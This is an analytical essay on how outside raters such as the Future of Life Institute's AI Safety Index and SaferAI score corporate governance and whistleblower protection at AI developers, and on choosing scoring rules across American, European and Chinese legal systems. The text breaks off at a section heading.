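# Scoring corporate governance and whistleblower protection at AI developers under different legal systems

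## The governance and whistleblower items, and the company law behind them

A safety rating is an outside organisation's published judgement of how carefully an AI developer handles the dangers of its systems. The rater draws up a list of questions, gathers evidence on each company and scores the answers on a set scale. Each question with its scale is called a rubric item. Raters have no right to inspect a company or its internal documents, so they rely on what the company publishes, what journalists uncover and what the company chooses to disclose in a questionnaire. A rating has no legal force, but regulators, investors and job applicants can use it to compare companies.

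Some rubric items are technical, such as whether the company tested a model for its usefulness to a weapons maker before releasing it. Others concern the company itself, such as who can stop a release that the chief executive wants and what happens to an engineer who reports a danger. The answers to these depend on company law and employment law, which differ from country to country, and the items grew out of American and British practice.

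The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) devotes one of its six domains, Governance and Accountability, to corporate governance and whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July. The index covers five developers that are American or belong to American groups (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three from China (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) and one from France (Mistral). The governance domain contains four of the index's 37 indicators, the institute's word for rubric items. It makes up a sixth of the overall grade, which is the average of the six domain scores.

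### How reviewers reach a governance grade

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. They searched company documents and news reports, and on 20 April they sent each developer a survey. Sixteen of its questions were about whistleblowing, the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by workers and other insiders. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, though Z.ai skipped those questions.

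Seven reviewers then read the evidence. The institute's biographies describe none of them as a specialist in company law. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer grades the domains closest to their own field and gives every company one letter per domain. On the governance sheet, an A means clear and enforceable accountability at all levels, a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity or uneven application, and an F means no credible framework. The letters are converted to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F), and the domain score is the average across reviewers.

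The institute does not set weights for the four indicators. One reviewer may care mostly about ownership and another mostly about retaliation (punishing whistleblowers by dismissal, demotion or lawsuit). Because individual grades are confidential, an outsider cannot tell which consideration produced a given C. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so a governance grade may come from fewer than seven people. The institute intends the scale to be absolute, with reviewers holding companies to the same expectations whatever their size or home country. That aim is reasonable but difficult to achieve, because the evidence that would satisfy those expectations differs between legal systems.

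The first of the four indicators, company structure and mandate, covers a firm's legal form, its owners and its directors' duties. Reviewers judge whether these allow the company to put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure when the stakes are high. The institute's staff look for legally binding mechanisms, such as public benefit corporation status, a cap on what investors can earn, and governing bodies with real powers.

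The other three indicators deal with whistleblowing. Policy transparency measures how much of a company's reporting policy outsiders can read. The tiers run from nothing, through fragments, to a full public policy, and the best companies would also publish figures on reports received and action taken. Policy quality is the only indicator scored mechanically. The institute's staff mark 29 sub-items from 0 to 10, drawing on an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive. The averages run from 5.7 for Anthropic to zero for DeepSeek and Z.ai. For reporting culture and track record, reviewers consider known cases, agreements that forbid departing staff to criticise the company, remarks by leaders, leaks, and resignations over safety. The institute suggests giving the last 24 months twice the weight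 of earlier years. One of its marks of good practice is an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

The nine governance grades follow, with the substance of each company's entry under structure and mandate.

| Developer | Governance grade | Structure entry on the grading sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Delaware public benefit corporation with a trust that selects directors |
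| OpenAI | C | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | C- | For-profit company (part of Google) |
| Meta | D+ | For-profit company |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | For-profit company |
| xAI | F | Former benefit corporation, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | F | For-profit company |
| Z.ai | F | For-profit company |
| Mistral | F | For-profit company |

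The two companies with unusual structures rank first, but they are also the only two that have published a full whistleblowing policy, so the table doesn't show which of these earned them their grades. Several companies got lower grades because of their conduct. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their written policies, and they criticized Meta most. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute's staff found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that.

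### SaferAI's items on boards and independent checks

No item in the governance domain directly covers whether a board committee reviews a model's release. The index covers that in its Safety Frameworks domain, which uses criteria from a second rater, SaferAI. A scorer therefore has to read both domains to see everything the index covers on board oversight (supervision of managers by a body that can question, overrule or replace them).

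SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risk. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a criterion scores 0% when the framework does not mention the principle and 100% when the company carries it out in an exemplary way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to twelve frameworks, none of them from Mistral or a Chinese developer.

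Twenty of SaferAI's criteria concern risk governance, and unlike the Future of Life Institute's indicators, they have fixed weights. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's scores from July 2025, lists the weights: 25% for decision-making, 20% each for audit, oversight, and advice and challenge, 10% for culture and 5% for transparency. The oversight weight is made up of 10% for a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk and 10% for governing bodies outside the board. The only criterion that covers whistleblowing, a strong speak-up culture, counts for about 3% of the governance score. In the governance domain of the institute's index, three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing. A developer with good committees but a bad record with its critics can therefore score respectably under SaferAI's criteria and poorly in the index's governance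 domain.

Stelling and her co-authors gave OpenAI 90% on the board committee criterion. They gave the same score to Naver, a South Korean internet company whose framework leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic received 25% because its whole board sees the risk reports but no designated committee handles them. It scored higher on the criterion for bodies outside the board, receiving 75% because it reports to a trust.

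Other criteria measure the independence of safety teams, meaning how well staff who judge risk are protected from those who want to release the product. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has a say over training and release decisions, earned 75% as an executive risk officer, although it was unclear whether the officer makes decisions or checks those of others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, earned 90% as an advisory body but only 50% for its ability to challenge decisions, because management can decide without it. Internal audit was rare, and Microsoft scored highest on it, at 50%. Total scores for risk governance ran from 49% for Anthropic to 7% for Cohere, with a median of 20%.

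These figures measure what a company has written in one kind of document. Microsoft and Amazon, which have had boards and auditors for decades, both scored in the twenties. Stelling and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that such companies have not written their ordinary governance into their frameworks. They add that a firm with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal controls than its score implies. Outsiders cannot rule that out for any company on the list.

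### Directors, shareholders and fiduciary duty

These items use terms from a particular model of the company. A company is a legal person, separate from its owners. Shareholders put in money in return for shares, which usually carry votes, and they use those votes to elect directors. The directors meet as a board, which sets the company's direction and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and other managers run the business from day to day. Companies in the United States and Britain normally have a single board, which may include both managers and outside directors. In large companies, committees of the board, such as those for audit or pay, do much of the supervision. The item wording "Has a committee of the board of directors" suits companies organized this way.

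Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and, in some systems, its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law ordinarily measures that duty by the shareholders' financial interest. British law is worded a little more broadly. Directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment, among other things.

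The case for scoring legal structure rests on this duty. The Future of Life Institute argues that during a race between developers, an ordinary for-profit structure may legally compel managers to favour shareholder returns even when the activity endangers society. This somewhat overstates the legal risk, because American courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, and a board that delayed a model could argue that a disaster would ruin the company. Dismissal is a more realistic threat, since shareholders who dislike a delay can elect other directors, who can appoint another chief executive, without a lawsuit. Who chooses the directors therefore matters at least as much as how their duty is worded.

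A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an American company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware's statute requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's founding document. This gives firm legal protection to a director who gives up revenue for safety. Enforcement is weak, however, because only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Ordinary shareholders still elect the board, and they can vote to give up PBC status.

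xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how easily that can happen. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company and became a benefit corporation the following month, with a purpose of material positive impact on society and the environment. In May 2024 it amended its charter again and dropped the status without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company was still presenting itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation a year later. Someone who had scored xAI on its legal form in early 2025 would probably have given credit for a status that no longer existed.

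### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

A mission lock is any arrangement that makes it hard for owners or managers to abandon a company's stated purpose. PBC status is a weak mission lock. Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a stronger one, which affects how directors are chosen or controlled.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can select and remove a share of Anthropic's directors. That share grows in steps over four years, as the company reaches time and funding milestones, until it is a majority. Investors can then no longer replace most of the board by ordinary vote. The trustees also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the corporation, and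 they choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

A supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement under "failsafe" provisions, and the majority required rises as the trust's power phases in. The trust has more say over appointments than over product releases. Anthropic's safety policy of April 2026 leaves ordinary release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who share the risk report behind each decision with the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that competitors already pose the same risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that it is unclear whether the trust could veto a decision in other cases.

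OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and end the nonprofit's control. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 the chairman of the nonprofit's board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed its reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. It holds equity that the company valued at about $130 billion and will receive more if the business reaches a valuation milestone.

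The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee can reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course. The institute advised OpenAI to take away the leadership's power to override the advisory group, which suggests that its reviewers thought the committee was too remote to be a sufficient safeguard on its own.

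A scorer could easily miss that Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when the company's value rises, while the OpenAI Foundation gains a great deal. The Foundation intends to fund its charitable work from its stake, starting with a $25 billion commitment. It is debatable whether a large stake makes the Foundation a more attentive owner or makes it more reluctant to restrain the company. Neither the trustees nor the Foundation has yet publicly stopped a major release against management's wishes, so raters are giving credit for formal powers that have not been publicly tested in this way.

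### The whistleblower laws that the index cites

The Future of Life Institute prints extracts from two American state laws, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), beside its whistleblowing indicators. It offers them as context and lets reviewers decide how much they matter. According to the institute, these laws were in force or due to take effect when evidence collection closed in June 2026; California's has applied since 1 January 2026.

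Both laws bar employers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. They also require the developer to run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise the same concerns anonymously and in good faith. The developer must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken.

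The California act protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an engineer on a safety team. A salesperson who overhears something alarming, or a researcher whose work has nothing to do with such incidents, would have to rely on California's general employment law. The institute's standard for a good policy is much wider and also covers contractors, suppliers, former staff and job applicants. The act's first ground for reporting is narrow too, because it excludes harm short of catastrophe.

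The laws also cover company governance. California requires large developers to describe how their internal practices ensure that they follow their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Illinois goes further and requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

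Neither extract requires a board committee, but a newer American document mentions one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signature is some evidence of intent, but a scorer would still need to confirm that the committee exists and identify its members and powers.

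### What "for-profit company" leaves out

For the structure indicator, the grading sheet has a long paragraph on Anthropic and a history of OpenAI going back to its founding. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Meta say only "For-profit company". Google DeepMind's adds only that it is part of Google.

The same label therefore covers a listed American company whose founder controls most of the votes, a cloud business inside a Chinese group, and a young French firm with venture investors. The entry does not show who elects the directors, whether employees choose any of them, whether a state investor (a government body or a fund it controls) owns shares, or whether a Chinese Communist Party branch or committee inside the company has a say in decisions. Any of these might restrain managers, push them toward a release, or make no difference, and reviewers who relied on the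 sheet could not tell which.

The indicator's definition covers legal structure, ownership and fiduciary obligations, which every company has in some form, so it does not compel this result. The examples narrow it, because all of them are devices that American AI companies have adopted to depart from the American default. Staff who search for a PBC, a capped return or an empowered trust will find a good deal to record in San Francisco but very little in Hangzhou or Paris.

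The short entries are defensible, because the indicator is about binding constraints that favour safety, and "for-profit company" is a complete and accurate finding for a company that has none. That may well be the case for Meta. But the same words would appear if staff had looked for an American legal device, failed to find it and stopped there, and the sheet does not show which happened. The indicator seems to have had little effect on the differences in grades among these five firms. Meta received a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D- and the other three an F, but their structure entries are identical, so the differences must come from the whistleblowing evidence or from what reviewers already knew.

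Legal requirements can also affect the scores without being identified as such. Meta told the institute that it is developing a channel for reports of "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which nearly matches the California act word for word. A reviewer could easily credit that to Meta as company policy. For the three Chinese developers, the institute writes in its published recommendations that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

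## Choosing a rule for scoring firms under different laws

That remark implies that a safety measure counts for less when a government has required it. The Future of Life Institute does not state this as a rule, and its grading scale suggests the opposite, because an absolute standard ought to credit a protection regardless of who required it. Scorers have to settle this question before they assess a company, since the same facts can earn very different marks depending on the answer.

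There are four rules to choose from. Under the same-items rule, the scorer marks every company on the same items and the same scale. Under the equivalents rule, the scorer also gives credit for a functional equivalent, a different legal or organisational arrangement that does the same job as the one an item names. Under the own-law rule, the scorer marks each company against what its own legal system makes possible. Under the description-only rule, the scorer describes each company's governance in words and gives no mark that compares legal systems. Scholars of comparative law and corporate governance have argued over versions of these rules for decades. One rating of technology companies has applied the same-items rule to Chinese firms through several editions.

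### The same items for everyone

One argument for the same-items rule is that the harm a model causes does not depend on where its developer is incorporated. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims are no better off because the developer's home country has no law on benefit corporations. The rule is also easy to apply. Companies can see in advance what will earn credit, and scorers do not have to judge whose legal excuses are good enough.

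This argument supports an equal standard of protection, but identical wording does not guarantee one. An item that names a device, such as public benefit corporation status, shows only whether the company has that device. Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani made a similar objection to commercial governance ratings in *The Elusive Quest for Global Governance Standards* (2009). When a company has many small shareholders, the main worry is that managers will entrench themselves, so ratings reward arrangements that make it easier to replace the board or take over the company. Those arrangements hardly matter when one owner controls the votes, because a takeover needs that owner's consent. The worry is then that the owner will enrich himself at the other shareholders' expense, for instance by having the company trade on poor terms with another business he owns. A single scale gives such a company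 credit for protections that do little there and overlooks the ones that would help.

Bebchuk and Hamdani wanted separate standards for companies with a controlling shareholder and companies without one, so two companies in the same country could be held to different standards. Meta's founder controls most of its votes and can therefore replace an independent director who resists him. Giving Meta the same credit for independent directors as another American company with scattered shareholders would be a mistake.

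Scorers can also get the law wrong. In 1998 Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published an "antidirector rights index" that scored countries on how well their law protected shareholders against directors. Its items were simple, such as whether shareholders could vote by mail, and more than a hundred articles went on to use it. In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010), Holger Spamann checked the coding with the help of local lawyers and corrected the values for 33 of 46 countries. The correlation between the original and corrected indices was only 0.53. With the corrected values, the finding that common-law countries such as Britain protect shareholders better than civil-law countries such as France was no longer statistically significant, and the index no longer predicted how stock markets developed.

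Spamann studied the written law of dozens of countries. Someone scoring nine AI developers has far fewer legal systems to learn and can afford to consult a lawyer in each. But the errors Spamann found were in answers to yes-or-no questions about published statutes. Questions about who really controls a release decision are harder, and scorers who don't know the local law are less likely to notice their mistakes.

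### How Ranking Digital Rights scored Chinese companies

Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit research project, rates large internet and telecoms companies on what they publish about protecting users' freedom of expression and privacy. It has used the same standards for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as for Google and Microsoft, so its record shows how the same-items rule works in practice.

Ranking Digital Rights (2020) includes a governance item on whistleblowing with four questions, two about staff training and two about reporting. The reporting questions ask whether the company clearly discloses a whistleblower programme through which employees can raise concerns about how it treats users' freedom of expression and, separately, their privacy. A full answer earns 100 points and a partial one 50. A company earns no points if it refuses to disclose the information or if no disclosure is found.

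None of the three Chinese companies earned a point on the reporting questions in the 2020 results of Ranking Digital Rights' *G3. Internal implementation*. Baidu and Alibaba earned all their points for privacy training. The table compares these scores with the companies' results in the 2025 edition.

| Company | Score on the whole item, 2020 | Disclosure that earned it | Overall index score, 2025 | Gain in governance score since 2022 |
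|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 25% | Privacy training | 33% | 11 points |
| Alibaba | 19% | Privacy training, only partial at group level | 33% | 21 points |
| Tencent | 0% | None | 30% | Nearly 15 points |

Facebook, Google and Microsoft all scored 100% on the item in 2020, but Amazon scored zero under the same American law. At least among the American companies, the item was measuring what they had chosen to publish rather than a difference between legal systems.

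The wording may have lowered the Chinese companies' scores too. A general reporting programme could still earn credit if the company had committed itself elsewhere to freedom of expression and privacy, in a way that made clear it would accept complaints about them. Alibaba and Tencent made their first human rights commitments only in time for the 2025 edition, so in 2020 an ordinary hotline for fraud or misconduct at either company would probably have earned nothing. "No disclosure found" in an old table therefore doesn't mean that employees had nowhere to report anything.

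The same problem is more serious when the law bans disclosure. Another item in the index scores companies on whether they publish data on government demands to remove content or restrict accounts. Under the 2020 guidance, researchers document cases where the law prevents this, but the company still loses the points. An earlier version, Ranking Digital Rights' *F7. Data about government requests*, says that in such a case "the law causes companies to be uncompetitive" and encourages companies to press for better laws. The project could have excluded these questions instead, because it already had a "not applicable" answer that removes a question from the average. A company that met seven of ten questions and was legally barred from meeting the other three would score 70% under the project's rule and 100% if those three were marked "not applicable".

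Under Ranking Digital Rights' *P11a. Data about government demands for user information*, a company can still earn some credit by listing the types of demand that the law forbids it to disclose. Alibaba scored 0% on this item in 2020.

In *Chinese tech giants can change*, Rebecca MacKinnon answered people who thought this treatment unfair. She wrote that the project acknowledges jurisdiction in its analysis but evaluates every company on the same human rights standards, because poor performance is "an objective fact with serious impact on people's lives". That is a good answer for someone deciding whether to trust a service with their messages. It is less helpful to someone judging the managers, since MacKinnon also calls Chinese companies "powerless" to protect users from their government. Pressing for better laws is not a realistic remedy for them either. She recounts that the authorities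 cancelled Ant Group's stock market listing after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators.

The same-items rule has also helped Chinese companies. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to tell users promptly about data breaches. Baidu and Tencent had disclosed nothing about breaches in the project's earlier editions, but by 2020 Alibaba and Baidu disclosed more about them than any other internet company in the index. The project gave them full credit for obeying the law, and a rule about protection should do the same.

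### Functional equivalents

The equivalents rule comes from comparative law, where the standard account is Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz's *An Introduction to Comparative Law* (third English edition, 1998). They hold that laws are comparable only if they fulfil the same function. The researcher states a practical problem without using the terms of any one legal system, finds out how each system deals with it, and then compares the solutions. For example, they would have the researcher ask how a foreign law protects people from being held to agreements they did not seriously intend, rather than what formalities it requires for a contract, since it may protect them without formalities.

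Scoring by function lets a company earn credit for a real constraint on its managers even if that constraint is unfamiliar in the United States. There is evidence that different systems can produce similar results. In *Globalizing Corporate Governance* (2001), Ronald Gilson distinguished convergence of form, where countries adopt the same legal rules, from convergence of function, where existing institutions adapt until they do the same job. He cited research finding that top executives of large companies in the United States, Germany and Japan tended to lose their jobs when results were poor, even though the three countries' companies had very different boards and owners.

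That evidence was persuasive because researchers could count dismissals and compare them with profits. AI safety has no comparable record, because governing bodies have hardly used their powers in public and the catastrophes they exist to prevent have not occurred. Anyone claiming that two arrangements are equivalent has to argue from the powers each gives to particular people and from whatever is known about how those powers have been used, which is weaker evidence than Gilson had.

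Zweigert and Kötz also presume that developed legal systems usually reach similar practical results, and they advise a researcher who finds a large difference to check whether the question was too narrow. This is sensible for a scholar who has missed something but risky for a rater, because someone who expects to find an equivalent usually will. Almost any company, for example, has a committee that could be described as supervising risk. Whoever proposes an equivalent therefore has to show that it passes a test that applies to every legal system.

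Pierre Legrand objects to the method as a whole. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), he argued that a rule takes its meaning from the culture of the people who interpret it, so the same words become a different rule when another country adopts them. He thinks the presumption of similarity leads scholars to explain away real differences. On this view, a scorer who treats a Communist Party organisation in a Chinese company as a kind of oversight committee overlooks the organisation's purpose.

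Legrand's objection has less force against a narrow question, such as whether anyone outside management can stop a release. A scorer can answer that in any country without a full account of the local legal culture. The objection has more force when an item depends on what people expect to happen. Two companies may have identically worded reporting channels, but staff may trust only one of them, which functional analysis of the documents will not reveal.

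Ralf Michaels is more sympathetic to functionalism, but he raises a difficulty that matters especially for ratings. In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (2006) he distinguishes several kinds of functionalism and defends a modest one, in which institutions are equivalent only with respect to a particular problem and may differ in everything else. He also doubts that the method can identify the better law, since institutions that are equivalent in one function are by definition equal in that respect, so choosing between them requires a further standard. A scorer who accepts a works council or a state shareholder as doing the job of a board committee has therefore settled only that the item applies. The scorer still has to judge how well the arrangement does the job, and the arrangement may also have effects the item doesn't cover, such as passing information to the government.

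### Marking a company against its own law

Supporters of the own-law rule argue that managers can be blamed only for choices they had. A score that changes with the law shows what legislators did, and investors or job applicants may care more about whether a company's leaders go beyond what the law requires. The institute's complaint that the Chinese developers' ratings reflect regulation rather than leadership makes sense only on this view.

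The own-law rule gives no credit for protections that the law requires. Meta would earn nothing for the reporting channel that California's act obliges it to run, even though its engineers can use it. A company in a country with strict laws would have to do much more than one in a country with lax laws to earn the same mark. A reader comparing the two marks could conclude that the companies were equally safe.

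It is also hard to judge what a legal system makes possible, as Ranking Digital Rights' record on Alibaba shows. The company scored zero on whistleblowing in 2020. By the 2025 edition, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited*, it had a confidential reporting channel covering privacy concerns and a board-level mechanism for overseeing compliance and risk. A sympathetic scorer might have excused the 2020 score as a product of the Chinese environment, but China had not become more liberal in the meantime. Jie Zhang, in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, attributes the improvement to foreign investors, whom the companies needed to win back after a regulatory crackdown and a collapse in their share prices.

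No similar change occurred on government demands. In 2025 Alibaba still published no figures on requests to restrict content, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited* and *Baidu, Inc* report that Tencent and Baidu published none either. The contrast helps to separate what political control prevents from what the companies had simply not done, but it became visible only after several editions had used the same standard. If the project had lowered its expectations for Chinese firms at the start, the scores could not have shown that those expectations were too low.

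A company's "own law" can also include more than one body of law. Chinese rules on monitoring and removing content bind foreign companies that do business in China, including Apple and LinkedIn, as Ranking Digital Rights (2019) pointed out when it explained the poor results of Baidu and Tencent. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and both markets impose their own governance rules. A scorer applying the own-law rule must decide which of these laws set the limit, and a company will propose the one that excuses the most.

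### Describing governance without scoring it

Someone discouraged by these difficulties may prefer to describe each company's governance without scoring it. Research on American companies, where data are plentiful and the law is broadly similar from firm to firm, lends this some support. In *The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (2008), Sanjai Bhagat, Brian Bolton and Roberta Romano reviewed the leading indices and found no consistent relation between a company's score and its performance. The best governance arrangements seemed to depend on the company's circumstances. They concluded that investors should be cautious about using the indices to decide how to vote or what to buy.

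These findings concern profits and share prices. Arrangements that do little for shareholders might still prevent a reckless release, so the study does not show that safety governance is pointless or impossible to measure. It does show that measurement is hard, because those indices failed to predict reliably even though they covered many companies and could be checked against results every year. Nobody can check a rating of nine AI developers in this way.

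The drawback of refusing to score companies is that they can ignore a description more easily than a low score. Tencent is the clearest example. The rating firm Sustainalytics downgraded it in November 2022, citing its role in Chinese censorship, and more than 40 European investors sold about $1.2 billion of its shares. According to Ranking Digital Rights, Tencent responded by strengthening its governance disclosures. Alibaba and Baidu commented on Ranking Digital Rights' assessments for the first time in the 2025 round.

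The changes at these companies were mostly in what they published. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental measures, said it was still unclear how the Chinese firms' new governance disclosures translated into practice. Companies under pressure from a rating tend to produce whatever it counts, so scoring them on documents will lead them to produce documents. A description works better than a score here, because the writer can report that a committee exists and that nobody outside the company knows whether it has ever met.

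Refusing to score governance may also act as an exemption, whatever the scorer intends. If only Chinese companies go unscored on governance, their overall marks rest on the remaining domains, which helps those with poor governance. If no company is scored on it, the rating loses one of the few parts that deal with who has the power to stop a release.

### The index's notes on Chinese regulation

The AI Safety Index attempts a compromise. For each domain, the institute's staff give reviewers a short account of how Chinese regulation "shapes company behavior and disclosure practices", covering national laws, local rules, technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. These notes are meant to help reviewers read the evidence on Chinese companies in that setting, without applying American and European assumptions about voluntary self-governance. Like the extracts from American state laws, the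 notes set no thresholds, and reviewers score every company on the same scale.

In the Summer 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute addressed the problem mainly with a caveat. The index then covered two Chinese firms, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now listed as Z.ai), and both failed overall. The institute warned in its key findings that the scores rewarded self-governance and information-sharing, norms it called far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI and so relied less on companies to govern themselves than the United States and Britain did.

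This kind of caveat leaves the grade unchanged and lets readers make their own allowance for the law. Ranking Digital Rights takes a similar approach in its *2020 RDR Index methodology*. Its researchers use companies' comments as context for the written report, and they change a score only if the company can point to a public document that supports the change. A reader who thinks the law excuses Tencent can read the explanation and adjust a known score. By contrast, reviewers for the other index see its notes before they grade, so any allowance is already in the grade, and readers cannot tell how large it is.

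The notes guard against ignorance of the law, which is a serious risk on a panel without company lawyers. But they leave each reviewer to choose a scoring rule. One may ignore the notes and give a company an F. Another may treat state supervision as equivalent to outside oversight and give the same company a C. The published grade would be a D, the average of answers to two different questions.

The effect of the notes is unclear from the grades. In Summer 2025 Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received a D+ for governance, ahead of Google DeepMind's D and Meta's D-. A year later, with notes explaining the Chinese setting in place, both Chinese firms received an F, while Google DeepMind and Meta had moved up. The notes evidently don't guarantee a higher grade. Little else can be concluded from the comparison, because only four of the reviewers served on both panels and the institute had moved its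 item on lobbying out of the governance domain, which may have hurt companies with no record of lobbying against regulation.

The institute could keep the notes and remove most of this uncertainty by telling reviewers which rule to apply to each item. If it prefers to let reviewers choose, it could ask each one which rule they followed and publish the answers without names.

### Which rule to use, and when

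The same-items rule is right when an item asks for something any company can do, whatever its legal form, and the reader wants to know how well people are protected. Among the index's governance items, publishing the reporting policy is the clearest case. Alibaba's progress suggests that the rule also suits much governance disclosure. If a law forbids what an item asks for, the company should still score zero, with the legal reason printed beside the score, and it should get credit for saying openly what it cannot disclose.

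The equivalents rule suits items that name an arrangement some countries do not have, including most of the index's items on company structure and most of SaferAI's on boards. To apply it, the scorer needs advice from someone who knows the local law and evidence about the particular company, since a statute may permit an arrangement that the company has not adopted. Without both, the scorer is likely to repeat the mistakes that Spamann corrected, or to accept an equivalent because it sounds familiar.

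The own-law rule measures how far managers have gone beyond what the law requires of them. An investor deciding whether to press a company for changes or an engineer choosing an employer may well want to know this. The score should appear separately, next to the one for protection, because averaging the two would make a company that did its best under a bad law look the same as one that did very little under a good one.

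A scorer should describe an arrangement without scoring it when they can establish that it exists but not what it does, or when it plausibly both strengthens and weakens governance, as a state shareholder with a veto might. The scorer should decide this for each arrangement after examining it, and state the reasons. To avoid rewarding secrecy, the scorer should treat a company that refuses to explain its own committee differently from one whose committee is well documented but still ambiguous.

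A single rating can use different rules for different items, such as one for reporting policies and another for ownership, as long as each item's rule is the same for every company. The scorer should also fix the rules before seeing the evidence, because it is easy to justify special treatment for a favoured company's legal system after that company has scored badly.

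## Turning each item into a question that any legal system can answer

The equivalents rule works only if the scorer knows each item's purpose, so the scorer has to rewrite any item that names a specific mechanism as a question about what that mechanism is meant to achieve. International standards also have to work for companies under many kinds of law, so a scorer can borrow much of their wording.

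### Board oversight

A safety committee exists so that the managers who want to release a model are not the only people who decide whether it is safe enough. The item therefore becomes a three-part question: is there a body that learns of serious risks in time, is it independent of the people who benefit from the release, and can it stop the release?

The G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, a non-binding standard that governments last revised in 2023, take a similar approach. They are meant to fit both companies with a single board and companies with separate management and supervisory boards, so they focus on what directors must be able to do. Directors should be able to exercise objective, independent judgement, and they need accurate, relevant and timely information to do so.

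The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. Some people are responsible for managing the risk, others support and monitor them, a separate body oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that it works. Oversight goes to a committee of "the management body in its supervisory function" or to one or more suitable independent bodies. The quoted phrase covers both the outside directors on a single board and a separate supervisory board, and "independent bodies" could include a trust like Anthropic's.

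All three parts of the question matter, as the American companies show. Meta's framework of April 2026 has the board oversee product and regulatory compliance but gives it no stated power over releases, which the Chief AI Officer must approve. Google DeepMind's framework, also from April 2026, allows a release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier version named several internal councils, but the institute still found it unclear which of the company's bodies could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Both companies belong to large listed groups with experienced boards, so they would have received full marks on an item that only checked for a board.

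### Mission lock

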